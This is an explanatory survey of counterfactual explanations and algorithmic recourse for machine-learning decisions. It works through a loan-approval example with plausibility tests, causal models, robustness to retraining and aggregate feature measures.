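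Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ in kind, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits never makes mistakes. A search can still turn a 3 into the nearest 9, which the classifier will correctly call a 9, so this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A smaller difference is that an attacker can use any input that is close enough, while a counterfactual has to be the closest. Otherwise it may include a change that had no effect on the prediction, such as a different gender, and an applicant might conclude that gender mattered. On this view, purpose doesn't distinguish the two, since someone might want a counterfactual in order to deceive the system.

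Freiesleben's argument about misclassification is convincing, and it is compatible with Pawelczyk and colleagues' results. An attack and an explanation method can return the same input, and neither method checks whether the model is right about it. In lending, this is also hard to check afterwards, because nobody knows whether an applicant with an income of 41, debt of 12 and one year in the job would repay if no such applicant exists. A plausibility test is a substitute for knowing the outcome. It can show that the model had similar cases to learn from, but not that the prediction is correct. Freiesleben warns that the dangerous adversarial examples are often realistic inputs that were missing from the training data.

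### Four plausibility tests

Suppose the bank's records contain four approved applicants with one year in the job, whose income and debt are (40, 11), (43, 12), (45, 14) and (50, 10). Two of our applicant's counterfactuals are (41, 12), which raises income, and (30, 6.5), which cuts debt.

The simplest test is the mean distance to the nearest training cases, which Liedeker and colleagues call closeness. With L2 distance and two neighbours, (41, 12) is 1.4 from one applicant and 2.0 from another, a mean of 1.7. The mean for (30, 6.5) is 12.5, so the first change, raising income, looks far more realistic. Dividing each feature by its MAD doesn't change the order.

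This test has no natural cut-off. The approved applicant at (50, 10) is on average 6.8 from the two nearest others, so a limit of 5 would reject a real customer as unrealistic. The result also depends on which cases the counterfactual is compared with. Liedeker and colleagues use the whole training set, so a counterfactual just past the decision boundary can score well because refused applicants surround it. *Counterfactual Training* sets a stricter standard, under which applicants who follow the advice should end up resembling people who have repaid their loans.

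The local outlier factor (LOF) deals with the cut-off by comparing a point's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

LOF(x) = average density around x's k nearest neighbours / density around x

Here, density is 1 divided by the average distance to the k nearest cases. If a neighbour's distance to its own kth-nearest case is larger than the distance to that neighbour, the formula uses the larger distance. *ElliCE* (2026) interprets a LOF of about 1 as meaning that a region is as dense as its surroundings, and a higher LOF as meaning that it is sparser. With k = 2, the LOF is 0.9 for (41, 12) and 2.5 for (30, 6.5). Guerrero and Rojas discard candidates with a LOF above 1.5, which would remove the debt answer but keep the real applicant at (50, 10), whose LOF is 1.3.

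The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, so it can miss a group of faulty records. If a data-entry error left several odd records close together, a counterfactual among them would look normal as long as the group had more than k members, where k is the number of neighbours used in the comparison. The result also depends on k, which the user chooses.

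A third test uses an autoencoder trained on real cases, which should reconstruct similar cases well and unusual ones badly. *Fair Recourse for All* therefore measures plausibility by the squared difference between a counterfactual and its reconstruction. Suppose the autoencoder has learned only that approved applicants owe about 12 thousand, so it stores the income and always fills in 12 for the debt. It reconstructs (41, 12) perfectly but turns (30, 6.5) into (30, 12), a squared error of 30.25. It would also reconstruct an income of 400 and a debt of 12 perfectly, although nobody in the records earns anything like that. A low error can therefore result from a simple rule that extends well beyond the data. The error can also be high for real cases that the autoencoder handles badly, such as those with rare categories.

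Finally, a density model estimates how common each combination of values is. The score is the logarithm of that estimate, called the log-likelihood. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, uses a neural network called a masked autoregressive flow as its density model. A much simpler model, which fits separate bell curves to the four applicants' incomes and debts, gives −4.0 for (41, 12) and −17.8 for (30, 6.5).

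These scores have no fixed meaning because they depend on the units of the data and on how well the model fits. Recording income in single units instead of thousands would lower every score by 6.9. If approved applicants formed two groups, with incomes around 40 and 80, a single bell curve would give its highest score to an income of 60, which nobody has. A more flexible model can avoid this error, but it needs enough data to learn the groups.

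| Test | Raise income (41, 12) | Cut debt (30, 6.5) | Real applicant (50, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to 2 nearest cases (lower is better) | 1.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| LOF with k = 2 (lower is better) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Autoencoder error (lower is better) | 0 | 30.25 | 4 |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −4.0 | −17.8 | −5.4 |

All four tests rate raising income as the more realistic change, and they rate a real approved applicant as less realistic than this invented one. They measure resemblance to past cases, so the scores depend on who applied before. If few people with low incomes and small debts have applied to this bank, paying off debt will score badly even if it is sensible for our applicant.

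### Paths through the data

A counterfactual can resemble real cases and still be out of reach. Suppose one group of approved applicants is close to ours but there are no cases in between, while a chain of real cases leads to another group further away. FACE, the method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, chooses the further group. It works as follows:

1. Treat each training case as a point and link points that are close together, leaving out changes that are impossible, such as becoming younger.
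2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a number that grows as the density at its midpoint falls. In their experiments, this number is the negative logarithm of the density.
3. List the possible destinations: cases in dense regions to which the model gives the desired prediction with enough confidence.
4. Find the cheapest route from the original input to any of these destinations, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.

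For example, a link of length 2 has a weight of 1.4 where the density is 0.5 and 6.0 where it is 0.05. A route through the denser region can therefore be four times as long and still have a lower total weight. For our applicant, a route might pass through refused applicants with incomes of 33 and 37 thousand and end at the approved applicant with an income of 40 thousand and debt of 11 thousand.

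Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a smooth series of real images. These examples illustrate the method but don't measure how useful its routes are. On the artificial data, strict settings produced no counterfactual and loose ones produced a bad one, so users have to tune the settings. A chain of records also shows only that different people have occupied each position, which is weaker evidence than one person having moved along the whole chain.

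FACE can also require too much memory for large datasets. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran it on only a sample of its data because the memory needed by a common implementation grows with the square of the number of cases. For the 48,842 people in the census data that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, that implementation would have to store about 2.4 billion entries. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) extends the idea behind FACE with a different kind of density model, and adds up the negative log-likelihood along the whole path instead of taking one value per link.

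### Whether a counterfactual connects to real cases

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose a different requirement in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that does not cross the decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same prediction. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that the model assigns to a class even though the region contains no correctly classified training case.

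Their test measures how common such pockets are around an original input. It draws a ball around the input, reaching to the nearest correctly classified case of another class, and fills it with random points. It keeps the points that get the same prediction as that case and groups those that lie close together. A group that contains the real case is justified. For the other groups, the test searches outwards in shells, adding further training cases, until each group either connects to a training case or stops growing.

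The researchers ran this test on four datasets with random forests, and also with a support vector classifier on one of them. Between 29% and 81% of the inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure was for data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The researchers also checked what three existing methods returned for inputs where at least 25% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Growing Spheres returned a justified counterfactual in 63% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. LORE, which minimises the number of changed features, did better, at 70% to 100%. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods that return counterfactuals further from the original input are more likely to avoid the pockets.

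Logistic regression, by design, has no unjustified counterfactuals, and neither does our loan model. Its approved inputs all lie on one side of a plane, so a straight line can join any two of them without leaving the approved side. As long as the bank has correctly approved one applicant, every approved input passes the test, even one with a debt of −50. The test therefore finds places where a model's boundary has a strange shape, but we need the other plausibility tests to rule out impossible values.

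These pockets are faults in the model, so another remedy is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* generates counterfactuals while a neural network is being trained and penalises the network when they differ from real cases of the target class. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples that the network learns to resist. In the experiments, this reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90% and made the models more robust to adversarial examples. The bank can use this remedy, but an outsider who has to explain the existing model cannot.

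### Disagreement between plausibility metrics

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, compared four methods on five datasets. They concluded that comparisons are unreliable when the methods ignore plausibility, because a method can do well on distance and sparsity and still produce meaningless explanations. Taking plausibility into account requires a dependable way to measure it.

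Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested whether existing measures agree. They ran five counterfactual methods on nine neural networks, six trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and three on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each of 100 images, they asked for a counterfactual in every other class. They then compared several scores, including these three:

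- IM1 divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class. Lower is better.
- Implausibility compares the counterfactual with real images of the target class. Despite the name, higher is better here, because the researchers used a measure of similarity instead of distance.
- Moran's I, which the researchers borrowed from geography, measures how similar neighbouring pixels are. It runs from −1 for a checkerboard to 1 for large smooth patches, and they treat higher values as better.

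The rank correlation between IM1 and implausibility was 0.014 over 22,877 counterfactuals for digits and −0.066 over 12,353 for photographs. It would be close to −1 if the two measures agreed. The correlation between Moran's I and implausibility was 0.262 for digits and 0.17 for photographs, where agreement would put it close to 1.

Changing the metric can reverse a ranking of methods. On the digits, the method alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 (1.08, against 1.60 to 3.46 for the others) but the worst implausibility score (0.14, against 0.50 to 0.57) and the worst Moran's I. One likely reason is that its search uses an autoencoder, so it partly optimises what IM1 measures.

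The study covers only images and didn't include LOF or log-likelihood, so the metrics may agree more on loan data with a few features. It also collected no human judgements, so it can't show which metric is right. Moran's I, for instance, can detect a checkerboard artefact but would give a high score to a smooth, meaningless blob. Still, a claim that one method's counterfactuals are more plausible than another's means little unless it names the metric, and ideally the result should hold under several metrics that the method doesn't optimise.

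### The Alien Zoo experiment

All these tests assume that realistic counterfactuals are better for the people who receive them. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested this assumption with an online game and found the opposite of what they expected.

Players chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens. A decision tree then predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink. Players didn't know that growth depended on the amount of plant 2, and only if they also fed the aliens one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to come from the model's training data.

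The researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded 26 for reasons such as rushing or failing attention checks, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Both groups improved, but the closest group improved more (p = 0.017 for the difference in how pack size changed over the game). The gap was significant only in the last two rounds, at 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

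Other measures showed no advantage for either group. Decision times fell equally, and both groups gave the feedback similar ratings for helpfulness and usability. When asked which plants mattered, the closest group got an average of 2.85 out of 5 right and the plausible group 3.21, but the difference was not significant. Only the plausible group scored significantly above the 2.5 expected from guessing, even though the closest group had become better at feeding the aliens.

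Kuhl and colleagues suggest that newcomers to an invented world have no sense of what is likely in it, so a realistic example has no special meaning for them. A counterfactual close to their own choice may seem more natural, be easier to understand, or motivate them by showing that they only just missed. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

The result is good evidence that restricting counterfactuals to the training data can have a drawback, because it makes them differ more from what the person did. It is much weaker evidence against requiring plausibility in general. Every combination of plants was possible in the game, and the full dataset contained all of them. The researchers trained the model on a sample so that the two kinds of feedback would differ. The closest group therefore never saw an impossible suggestion, such as a negative debt, and a player could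 follow any suggestion in the next round. The experiment measured the drawback of requiring plausibility in a setting with almost no unrealistic suggestions to rule out. Kuhl and colleagues limit the result to novices exploring an unfamiliar system and say that it needs confirmation in larger studies.

*For Better or Worse* (2023) later used the same game to compare players who saw counterfactuals with better results, worse results or a mixture of the two against players who saw none. Players who saw only better results improved most, and those who saw no counterfactuals improved least. This supports using the game to measure learning, but the study didn't compare the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones.

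People may also prefer counterfactuals other than the ones that help them learn. In a small exploratory survey, *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* found that participants preferred counterfactuals further from the original input because these looked more like a detailed plan of action.

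## Checking that a person could make the change and that it would still work

A counterfactual can resemble many real customers and still be useless as advice. Plenty of people may earn 41 thousand, but our applicant may have no way to reach that income. Whether a counterfactual gives someone recourse depends on which features they can change, what else changes with those features, and whether the bank will still approve the new input when they apply again.

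### Which features may change

Most methods rule out impossible changes with a hand-written list of limits. For example, race can't change, age can only rise, and debt can't fall below zero. Our applicant's years in the job can rise by one for each year that passes, or drop back to zero if they leave.

Limits can also link one feature to another. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, use two rules for census data: age may not fall, and anyone who reaches a higher level of education must also be older. They train an autoencoder to generate counterfactuals, with a penalty when its output breaks a rule. A penalty makes violations rarer but can't rule them out, so a program should still check each finished counterfactual.

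Sorting features only into "changeable" and "fixed" is too crude, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it changes when they save or earn more. The search will miss every route that works by improving the score if it is marked as fixed, but if it is marked as changeable, the search may recommend raising it by 40 points without saying how. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish features that can never change, such as race, from those that change only through something else, such as a credit score, and those that a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance.

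### People with no way to get approval

Strict limits on allowed changes can leave a person with no counterfactual. For a linear model, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues can prove that none exists. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) extends the check to any model by building a person's reachable set, the inputs they could get to within the limits, and running the model on each one. The person has recourse if the model approves at least one of these inputs, and has no recourse if the set is complete and the model approves none.

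Suppose again that within a year our applicant can earn up to 2 thousand more and pay off up to 3 thousand of debt, in whole thousands. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 reachable inputs. With one year in the job, the best of them scores −0.3, so the bank refuses them all. But by then the applicant will have been in the job for two years, which raises every score by 0.3, and an income of 32 with a debt of 9 scores exactly 0. The earlier proof that this applicant had no recourse was correct for its limits, but those limits kept time in the job fixed at one year.

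The reachable set doesn't depend on the model, so a bank can build it once and use it to compare several models before choosing one. But the set can be very large. Ten features with five possible values each give nearly 10 million inputs. *Prediction without Preclusion* therefore starts with only part of each person's set. If the model approves any input in that part, the person is certified as having recourse. The program flags everyone else as possibly having no recourse and builds the full set only for them.

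### What else changes with a feature

The counterfactual "11 thousand more in income" fails if our applicant has to change jobs to earn it, because their years in the job then go back to 0. They would then need an income of 44 thousand, 14 thousand more than they earn now.

Side effects can also help. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare a person who moves to a better-paid job with one who waits for a raise. The person who changes jobs falls short of the boundary, while the one who waits may cross it with a smaller increase than the explanation specified. If our applicant could get a raise by staying two more years, an income of 35 would be enough, because the extra time adds 0.6 to the score.

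Karimi and colleagues developed a method to address this objection. They model the person's action as an intervention in a structural causal model, rather than changing features one by one. A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each feature as a function of the features that cause it and a term for everything unobserved.

In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would ask for a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + leftover. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

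1. Work out the leftover term from the person's actual features. Here it is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the feature that the person acts on to its new value, for example a salary of $85,000.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. Karimi and colleagues measure the effort an action takes by dividing each change the person makes by the range of that feature. On this measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly. The resulting input is further from the original than the ordinary counterfactual is, because both features have changed, but the person has to act on only one. The action that takes the least effort may not lead to the closest input, so a search for one may not find the other.

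Using data on German borrowers, Karimi and colleagues calculated ordinary and causal advice for 50 people with an unfavourable prediction. The ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period by two months.

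These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers estimated the causal equations from the data and then assumed those equations were true when comparing the two kinds of advice. They also prove that, under this assumption, the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than the ordinary advice.

Someone also has to decide whether an action adds to the existing causes or overrides them. A person who borrows from relatives to raise their balance will probably keep saving 30% of their salary, so the borrowed money adds to those savings. But if a farmer builds a heated greenhouse, the outside temperature no longer determines how warm the crops are.

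Our applicant's problem is different again, because a higher income doesn't shorten anyone's time in a job. Changing employers affects both income and time in the job, so the causal model needs "change employers" as a separate action. Karimi and colleagues recognise such cases but leave them to later work.

A causal link between two features can mean that no change to one of them is large enough to alter the decision. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 needs another 0.5 of income if spending stays the same. If spending rises by 0.6 for each extra unit of income, they need another 1.25. If it rises by 1 or more, no raise will be enough.

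### When nobody knows the causal model

Usually nobody knows these equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee recourse, however much data they have, unless the action changes only features that affect no other feature. The proof uses two causal models that fit every possible observation and experiment equally well but differ on what would have happened to a particular person. To find out which model is right, someone would have to see the same person both with and without the action.

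Two methods can be used in place of a guarantee. The first averages over many possible equations and can require the expected prediction to clear the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second estimates the average effect of the action on people similar to the applicant. It needs fewer assumptions, but the average can be wrong for any one person. Both methods require a causal graph, which shows which features affect which.

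The causal graph may be uncertain too. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant where the data fit both the assumption that savings reduce debt and the assumption that debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each assumption fails under the other. An action that sets both savings and debt works under both assumptions and takes slightly more effort.

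Li and colleagues list all the graphs that are consistent with the data, fit equations to each, and search for the easiest action that works under every one. Some people then get no recommendation. For example, someone may be able to change only their savings, while the lender's model depends only on their debt. If nobody knows whether savings affect debt or debt affects savings, no action works under every graph. The researchers therefore also tried requiring an action to work under only 80% of the graphs.

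In a simulation with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, the looser 80% rule raised the number of people who got a recommendation from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number for whom it worked fell from 251 to 184. A bank that counted only how many applicants got a recommendation would therefore choose the worse rule. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but the 80% rule accepts an action that fails under up to four of the 20 graphs, and one of those may be the true one.

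In a simulated loan problem, the permitted actions mattered more than the rule. The strict method found an action for more than 90% of applicants when they could act on their savings directly. When they couldn't, it found one for 20% with four possible graphs and 2% with eight. Li and colleagues could count true successes only because they had written the true causal model themselves, which a real bank can't do.

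Even a correct causal model describes the person as they were when they first applied. Plečko and colleagues compare recourse to retaking an exam. A student who failed is told to attend office hours and tries again two weeks later, with the same ability but different amounts of sleep and stress. Predicting the second result requires knowing how much the unobserved factors carry over from the first attempt. Plečko and colleagues propose learning this from records of the same people before and after they act, which few datasets contain.

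### Four hidden assumptions

Side effects are only part of the criticism by Barocas and colleagues. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that counterfactual explanations are useful to the people who receive them:

1. A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. But "raise your income" could mean a new job, a raise or longer hours, and each affects the other features differently.
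2. The training data show how to compare changes. With the MADs used earlier, 5 thousand in income counts as much as one year in a job. At a second bank, where the MAD of income is 5 instead of 10, only 2.5 thousand would count as much as a year, and the closest counterfactual for our applicant would be to cut debt instead of raising income. Nothing about the applicant has changed.
3. The decision is separate from the rest of the person's life. But someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to please a lender.
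4. The model is stable, moves steadily in one direction as a feature changes, and gives a yes-or-no answer. But a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so that an applicant who waits too long loses out. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that lead to an expensive loan may not lead to a cheap one.

Barocas and colleagues also worry about what explanations leave out. An applicant told only that they need more income doesn't know that changing jobs will count against them. A search limited to features that people can change may also hide that the decision depended largely on something like race, and leave them believing that they controlled the result.

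Giving people more information has a drawback for the lender, because a large enough set of counterfactuals reveals the model. Three are enough for our loan model. The single-feature answers of 11 thousand more income, 5.5 thousand less debt and 3.67 more years are three points that determine a plane. Our applicant could use them to work out that the weights have the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 and predict the bank's decision on anyone.

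### What a complete counterfactual would state

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that many counterfactual explanations are "not false so much as under-specified". A changed input that gets a different prediction shows how the model behaves. If a bank presents it as an explanation, advice or grounds for an appeal, it must also take account of the world outside the model. The paper identifies three faults.

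One mistake is to leave out the range of alternatives considered, which can decide whether a counterfactual is true, as with Caesar and the atom bomb. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that choosing this range has ethical consequences. "You would have got the loan with less debt" is true of our applicant if the alternatives include cutting the debt by 5.5 thousand, but false if the applicant could pay off only 3 thousand.

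Another fault is holding features constant when they depend on the feature that changes. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) repeats this complaint from Karimi and colleagues, and Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career. The remaining fault is giving advice without considering the person who is supposed to use it and the institution that is supposed to respond.

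To address this, the paper proposes a six-item "counterfactual contract". The right-hand column below shows one way to fill it in for our applicant.

| Item | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The outcome to explain and its alternative | Refusal instead of approval at the standard interest rate |
| Modal space | Which alternatives count as possible | Incomes and debts within the applicant's reach in a year |
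| Causal commitments | What affects what | Changing jobs resets years in the job to 0 |
| Admissible actions | What the person may do | Change jobs, repay debt or wait |
| Stability assumptions | How long the decision rule stays the same | The bank keeps its formula for 12 months |
| Answerability relation | Who answers to whom, and for what | The bank answers to the applicant, who may appeal or reapply |

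The paper describes these as separable, so a counterfactual can get one right and another wrong. For example, an income of 44 correctly accounts for the job change but still fails if the bank changes its formula before the applicant returns.

The contract is most useful as a checklist for advice. Someone who only wants to know how the bank's formula treats income needs the contrast and a range of inputs, but not a list of permitted actions. Stating an assumption also doesn't make it true. Every recommendation in Li and colleagues' simulation came with an explicit causal graph, yet more than half failed under the looser rule.

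### Letting people state their own limits and costs

Lenders who don't know what people can change could ask them. DiCE lets users set a weight for each feature, and *GAM Coach* (2023) is interactive. Markou and colleagues describe FCEGAN, which lets users mark the features they can change each time they ask for a counterfactual.

The best recommendation can depend on how hard each change is for the person. L1 distance with MAD is smaller for raising our applicant's income by 11 thousand than for cutting the debt by 5.5 thousand. But if the applicant finds paying off a thousand of debt no harder than earning an extra thousand, cutting the debt takes at most half the effort.

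Barocas and colleagues think this approach is promising but doubt it solves the problem. People may be unable to list every constraint that matters, and many constraints are private. A person who can't change jobs because they have a new baby or an ageing parent to care for may not want to tell a lender. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender has to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

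A list of varied counterfactuals avoids the intrusion, since applicants can choose from it without giving reasons. But the list exposes the model, as in the example of the three points on the plane. Lenders and applicants can't both keep all their secrets, and at present the lender decides whose are disclosed. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

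Applicants may also hold back information when they first apply, because it is private or takes effort to collect. In *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) designed a method that selects the next item to request by how much it would add to the explanation relative to the burden of providing it. The method also attaches a statistical guarantee to advice based on a partial application, so that the person can decide whether to act now or supply the rest first.

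### Safety margins for retraining

Advice also has to keep working after the model is retrained, which banks do when the economy or their customers' behaviour changes. If retraining lowers the constant in our loan model from −2.0 to −2.3, the applicant needs an income of 44 instead of 41, or 47 if they had to change jobs. The closest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies exactly on the decision boundary, so any decrease in the constant makes it invalid.

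One remedy is to aim past the boundary. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) describes ROAR, an influential early method that looks for a change that works for every model whose parameters lie within a chosen distance of the current ones. In effect, it tests each candidate change against the least favourable of these models. If the constant might fall by up to 0.3, our applicant would need to aim for an income of 44 thousand, an increase of 14 thousand instead of the original 11.

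Uncertainty about the weights can add much more to the required change, because the model multiplies each weight by the whole value of the feature. If the weight on income might also fall from 0.10 to 0.09, the applicant needs an income of 48.9.

Nobody knows in advance how far a model will move, so the margin is a guess, and the applicant bears the consequences if it is wrong. In our example, the extra 3 thousand of income turns out to be unnecessary if the constant stays at −2.0, and even an income of 44 is too low if the constant falls to −2.5.

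Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed moving this risk to the lender by having the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant made the change, the bank would have to grant the loan even if its model had changed since. The applicant would then need only 41. This would commit the bank to some loans that it would otherwise refuse under its new model, so it would have good reason to put an expiry date on its promises.

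### Equally accurate models that disagree

A counterfactual can also fail because the bank might just as well have chosen another model. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity: several models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for some individuals. Suppose the bank has a second model that is as accurate as the first but gives less weight to income and more to debt:

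score = 0.05 × income − 0.30 × debt + 0.30 × years in job + 0.7

Our applicant scores −1.1 under this model too. Cutting the debt by 5.5 thousand leads to approval under both models. Raising income by 11 thousand leads to approval only under the original model, because the second model then gives a score of −0.55. An applicant who had raised their income by that amount would need another 11 thousand if the bank switched to the second model.

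Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, call this additional cost the "cost of negative surprise". They compared methods that look for the smallest change with methods that also require the counterfactual to resemble real data. With a single fixed model, the realistic counterfactuals require larger changes. In theory, these changes are at most twice as large if a generative model represents the data perfectly. Real generative models don't, so the gap is probably larger in practice. In experiments on real data, the realistic counterfactuals were more likely to remain valid under other models.

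This is an argument for plausibility that doesn't depend on how people react to an explanation. But it describes a tendency that doesn't hold for every applicant. In our example, raising income did better than cutting debt on all four plausibility tests, yet it is the change that fails under the second model.

A more direct approach is to test each change against all the competing models. Jabbari fixes a budget, which is the most that a person can spend on changes, and looks for the change within it that does best under the least favourable model. The algorithm works as follows:

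1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the change within the budget that gets the best weighted result across the models.
3. Increase the weights of the models under which this change does worst.
4. Repeat, so that later changes concentrate on the models that are hardest to satisfy.

The models can be of different types, such as neural networks and decision trees. In experiments on one artificial and five real datasets, a larger budget generally made the changes valid under more models, while a more diverse set of models could reduce validity substantially. Sometimes no change works for all the models. If our applicant could raise only their income and had a budget of 11 thousand, no change would work for both of the bank's models, since the second requires 22 thousand.

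### When many people take the same advice

Advice that works for one person can stop working when thousands follow it. People may raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by opening credit card accounts they don't need. If our applicant clears 5.5 thousand of debt with a private loan from a cousin, the bank's records improve but the applicant owes as much as before. When enough people do this, the model becomes less accurate and the bank retrains it, after which the original advice may no longer work.

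Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, account for this feedback when designing the predictive model. Their causal model covers the true outcome, such as repayment, as well as the features, so they can calculate whether an action makes someone more likely to repay or only raises their score. They then look for a stable predictive model, one that the bank would get again if it retrained on people who had responded to it. To find it, they repeatedly release a model, predict how people will respond and retrain. They prove that this process converges as long as people don't respond too strongly.

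In experiments on credit data, models designed this way gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. But the approach requires causal knowledge that banks usually lack. It also assumes a linear score and effort that grows with the square of the change. Under these assumptions, the formula recommends the same action to everyone, whatever their starting point.

Advice can fail even if the scoring formula never changes, because the number of approvals may be limited. Suppose the bank can fund only 100 loans, and ten of the 100 people it approves have scores between 0 and 0.2. If one refused applicant raises their score to 0.2, they replace the lowest scorer. If fifty do so, 90 people still have higher scores, so only ten of the fifty get loans and the other forty are refused despite following the bank's advice.

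*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) lets the lender plan for a higher threshold by choosing whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. In experiments on two artificial and four real datasets, advice that anticipated the higher threshold was considerably more likely to work than advice aimed at the old one. Personal targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort from people, while a single target for everyone often required less effort to achieve low and medium success rates.

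If the number of loans is fixed, though, no plan can increase the number of people who get one. Each applicant who succeeds by following the advice gets a loan that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and Jabbari's measure of success counts only the people the bank initially refused.

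## Measuring a feature's or a group's effect from many counterfactuals

A single counterfactual shows one way to change a model's decision about one person. A bank that wants to know how strongly its model depends on income, or whether approval is harder to get for one group than for another, has to generate counterfactuals for many people and summarize them in a number, called a change-impact measure. Some of these measures track how often a feature changes, others how often changing it is enough to change the decision, and others how far people are from approval.

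Three refused applicants score −0.4, −1.1 and −1.8, and the second is the applicant from the earlier example. We assume each can raise their income by at most 12 thousand, pay off at most 3 thousand of debt and stay in their job for at most 3 more years.

### How often a feature changes

The simplest measure is the change frequency:

change frequency of a feature = counterfactuals that change the feature / all counterfactuals

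*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019), a set of auditing tools built on a genetic algorithm, uses this count to show which features matter most to a model. *FACEGroup* (2024) applies the same count to the members of a group. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* generates counterfactuals for each person, usually one to eight, and averages the results.

A feature's frequency depends on the distance function as well as on the model. If we ignore the limits and keep the bank's formula the same, the closest counterfactual under L1 divided by MAD changes only income for all three applicants, so income has a frequency of 1, and debt and years in the job have 0. Under plain L1, years in the job has a frequency of 1 and the others have 0. Under L2, all three features have a frequency of 1. Frequency also doesn't reflect the size of a change, so raising income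 by 1 thousand counts as much as raising it by 18 thousand.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Another approach is to control which features the search may change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* defines two measures in this way:

necessity = valid counterfactuals that change only this feature / counterfactuals requested

sufficiency = share of valid counterfactuals when every feature may change − share when this feature must keep its value

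"Necessary" and "sufficient" both refer to the original prediction. If changing income alone would lead to approval, the applicant's present income was necessary for the refusal. If no change to the other features would lead to approval, the applicant's present income was sufficient for the refusal.

With one counterfactual requested per applicant, the results are:

| Feature | Weight | Largest allowed change | Largest gain in score | Necessity | Sufficiency |
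|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.10 | +12 | 1.2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Debt | −0.20 | −3 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Years in job | 0.30 | +3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |

Changing income alone gets the applicants at −0.4 and −1.1 approved, while changing years in the job alone does so only for the applicant at −0.4, even though the weight on years is three times larger. A feature's necessity depends on its weight multiplied by how far it can change, and income can change much further.

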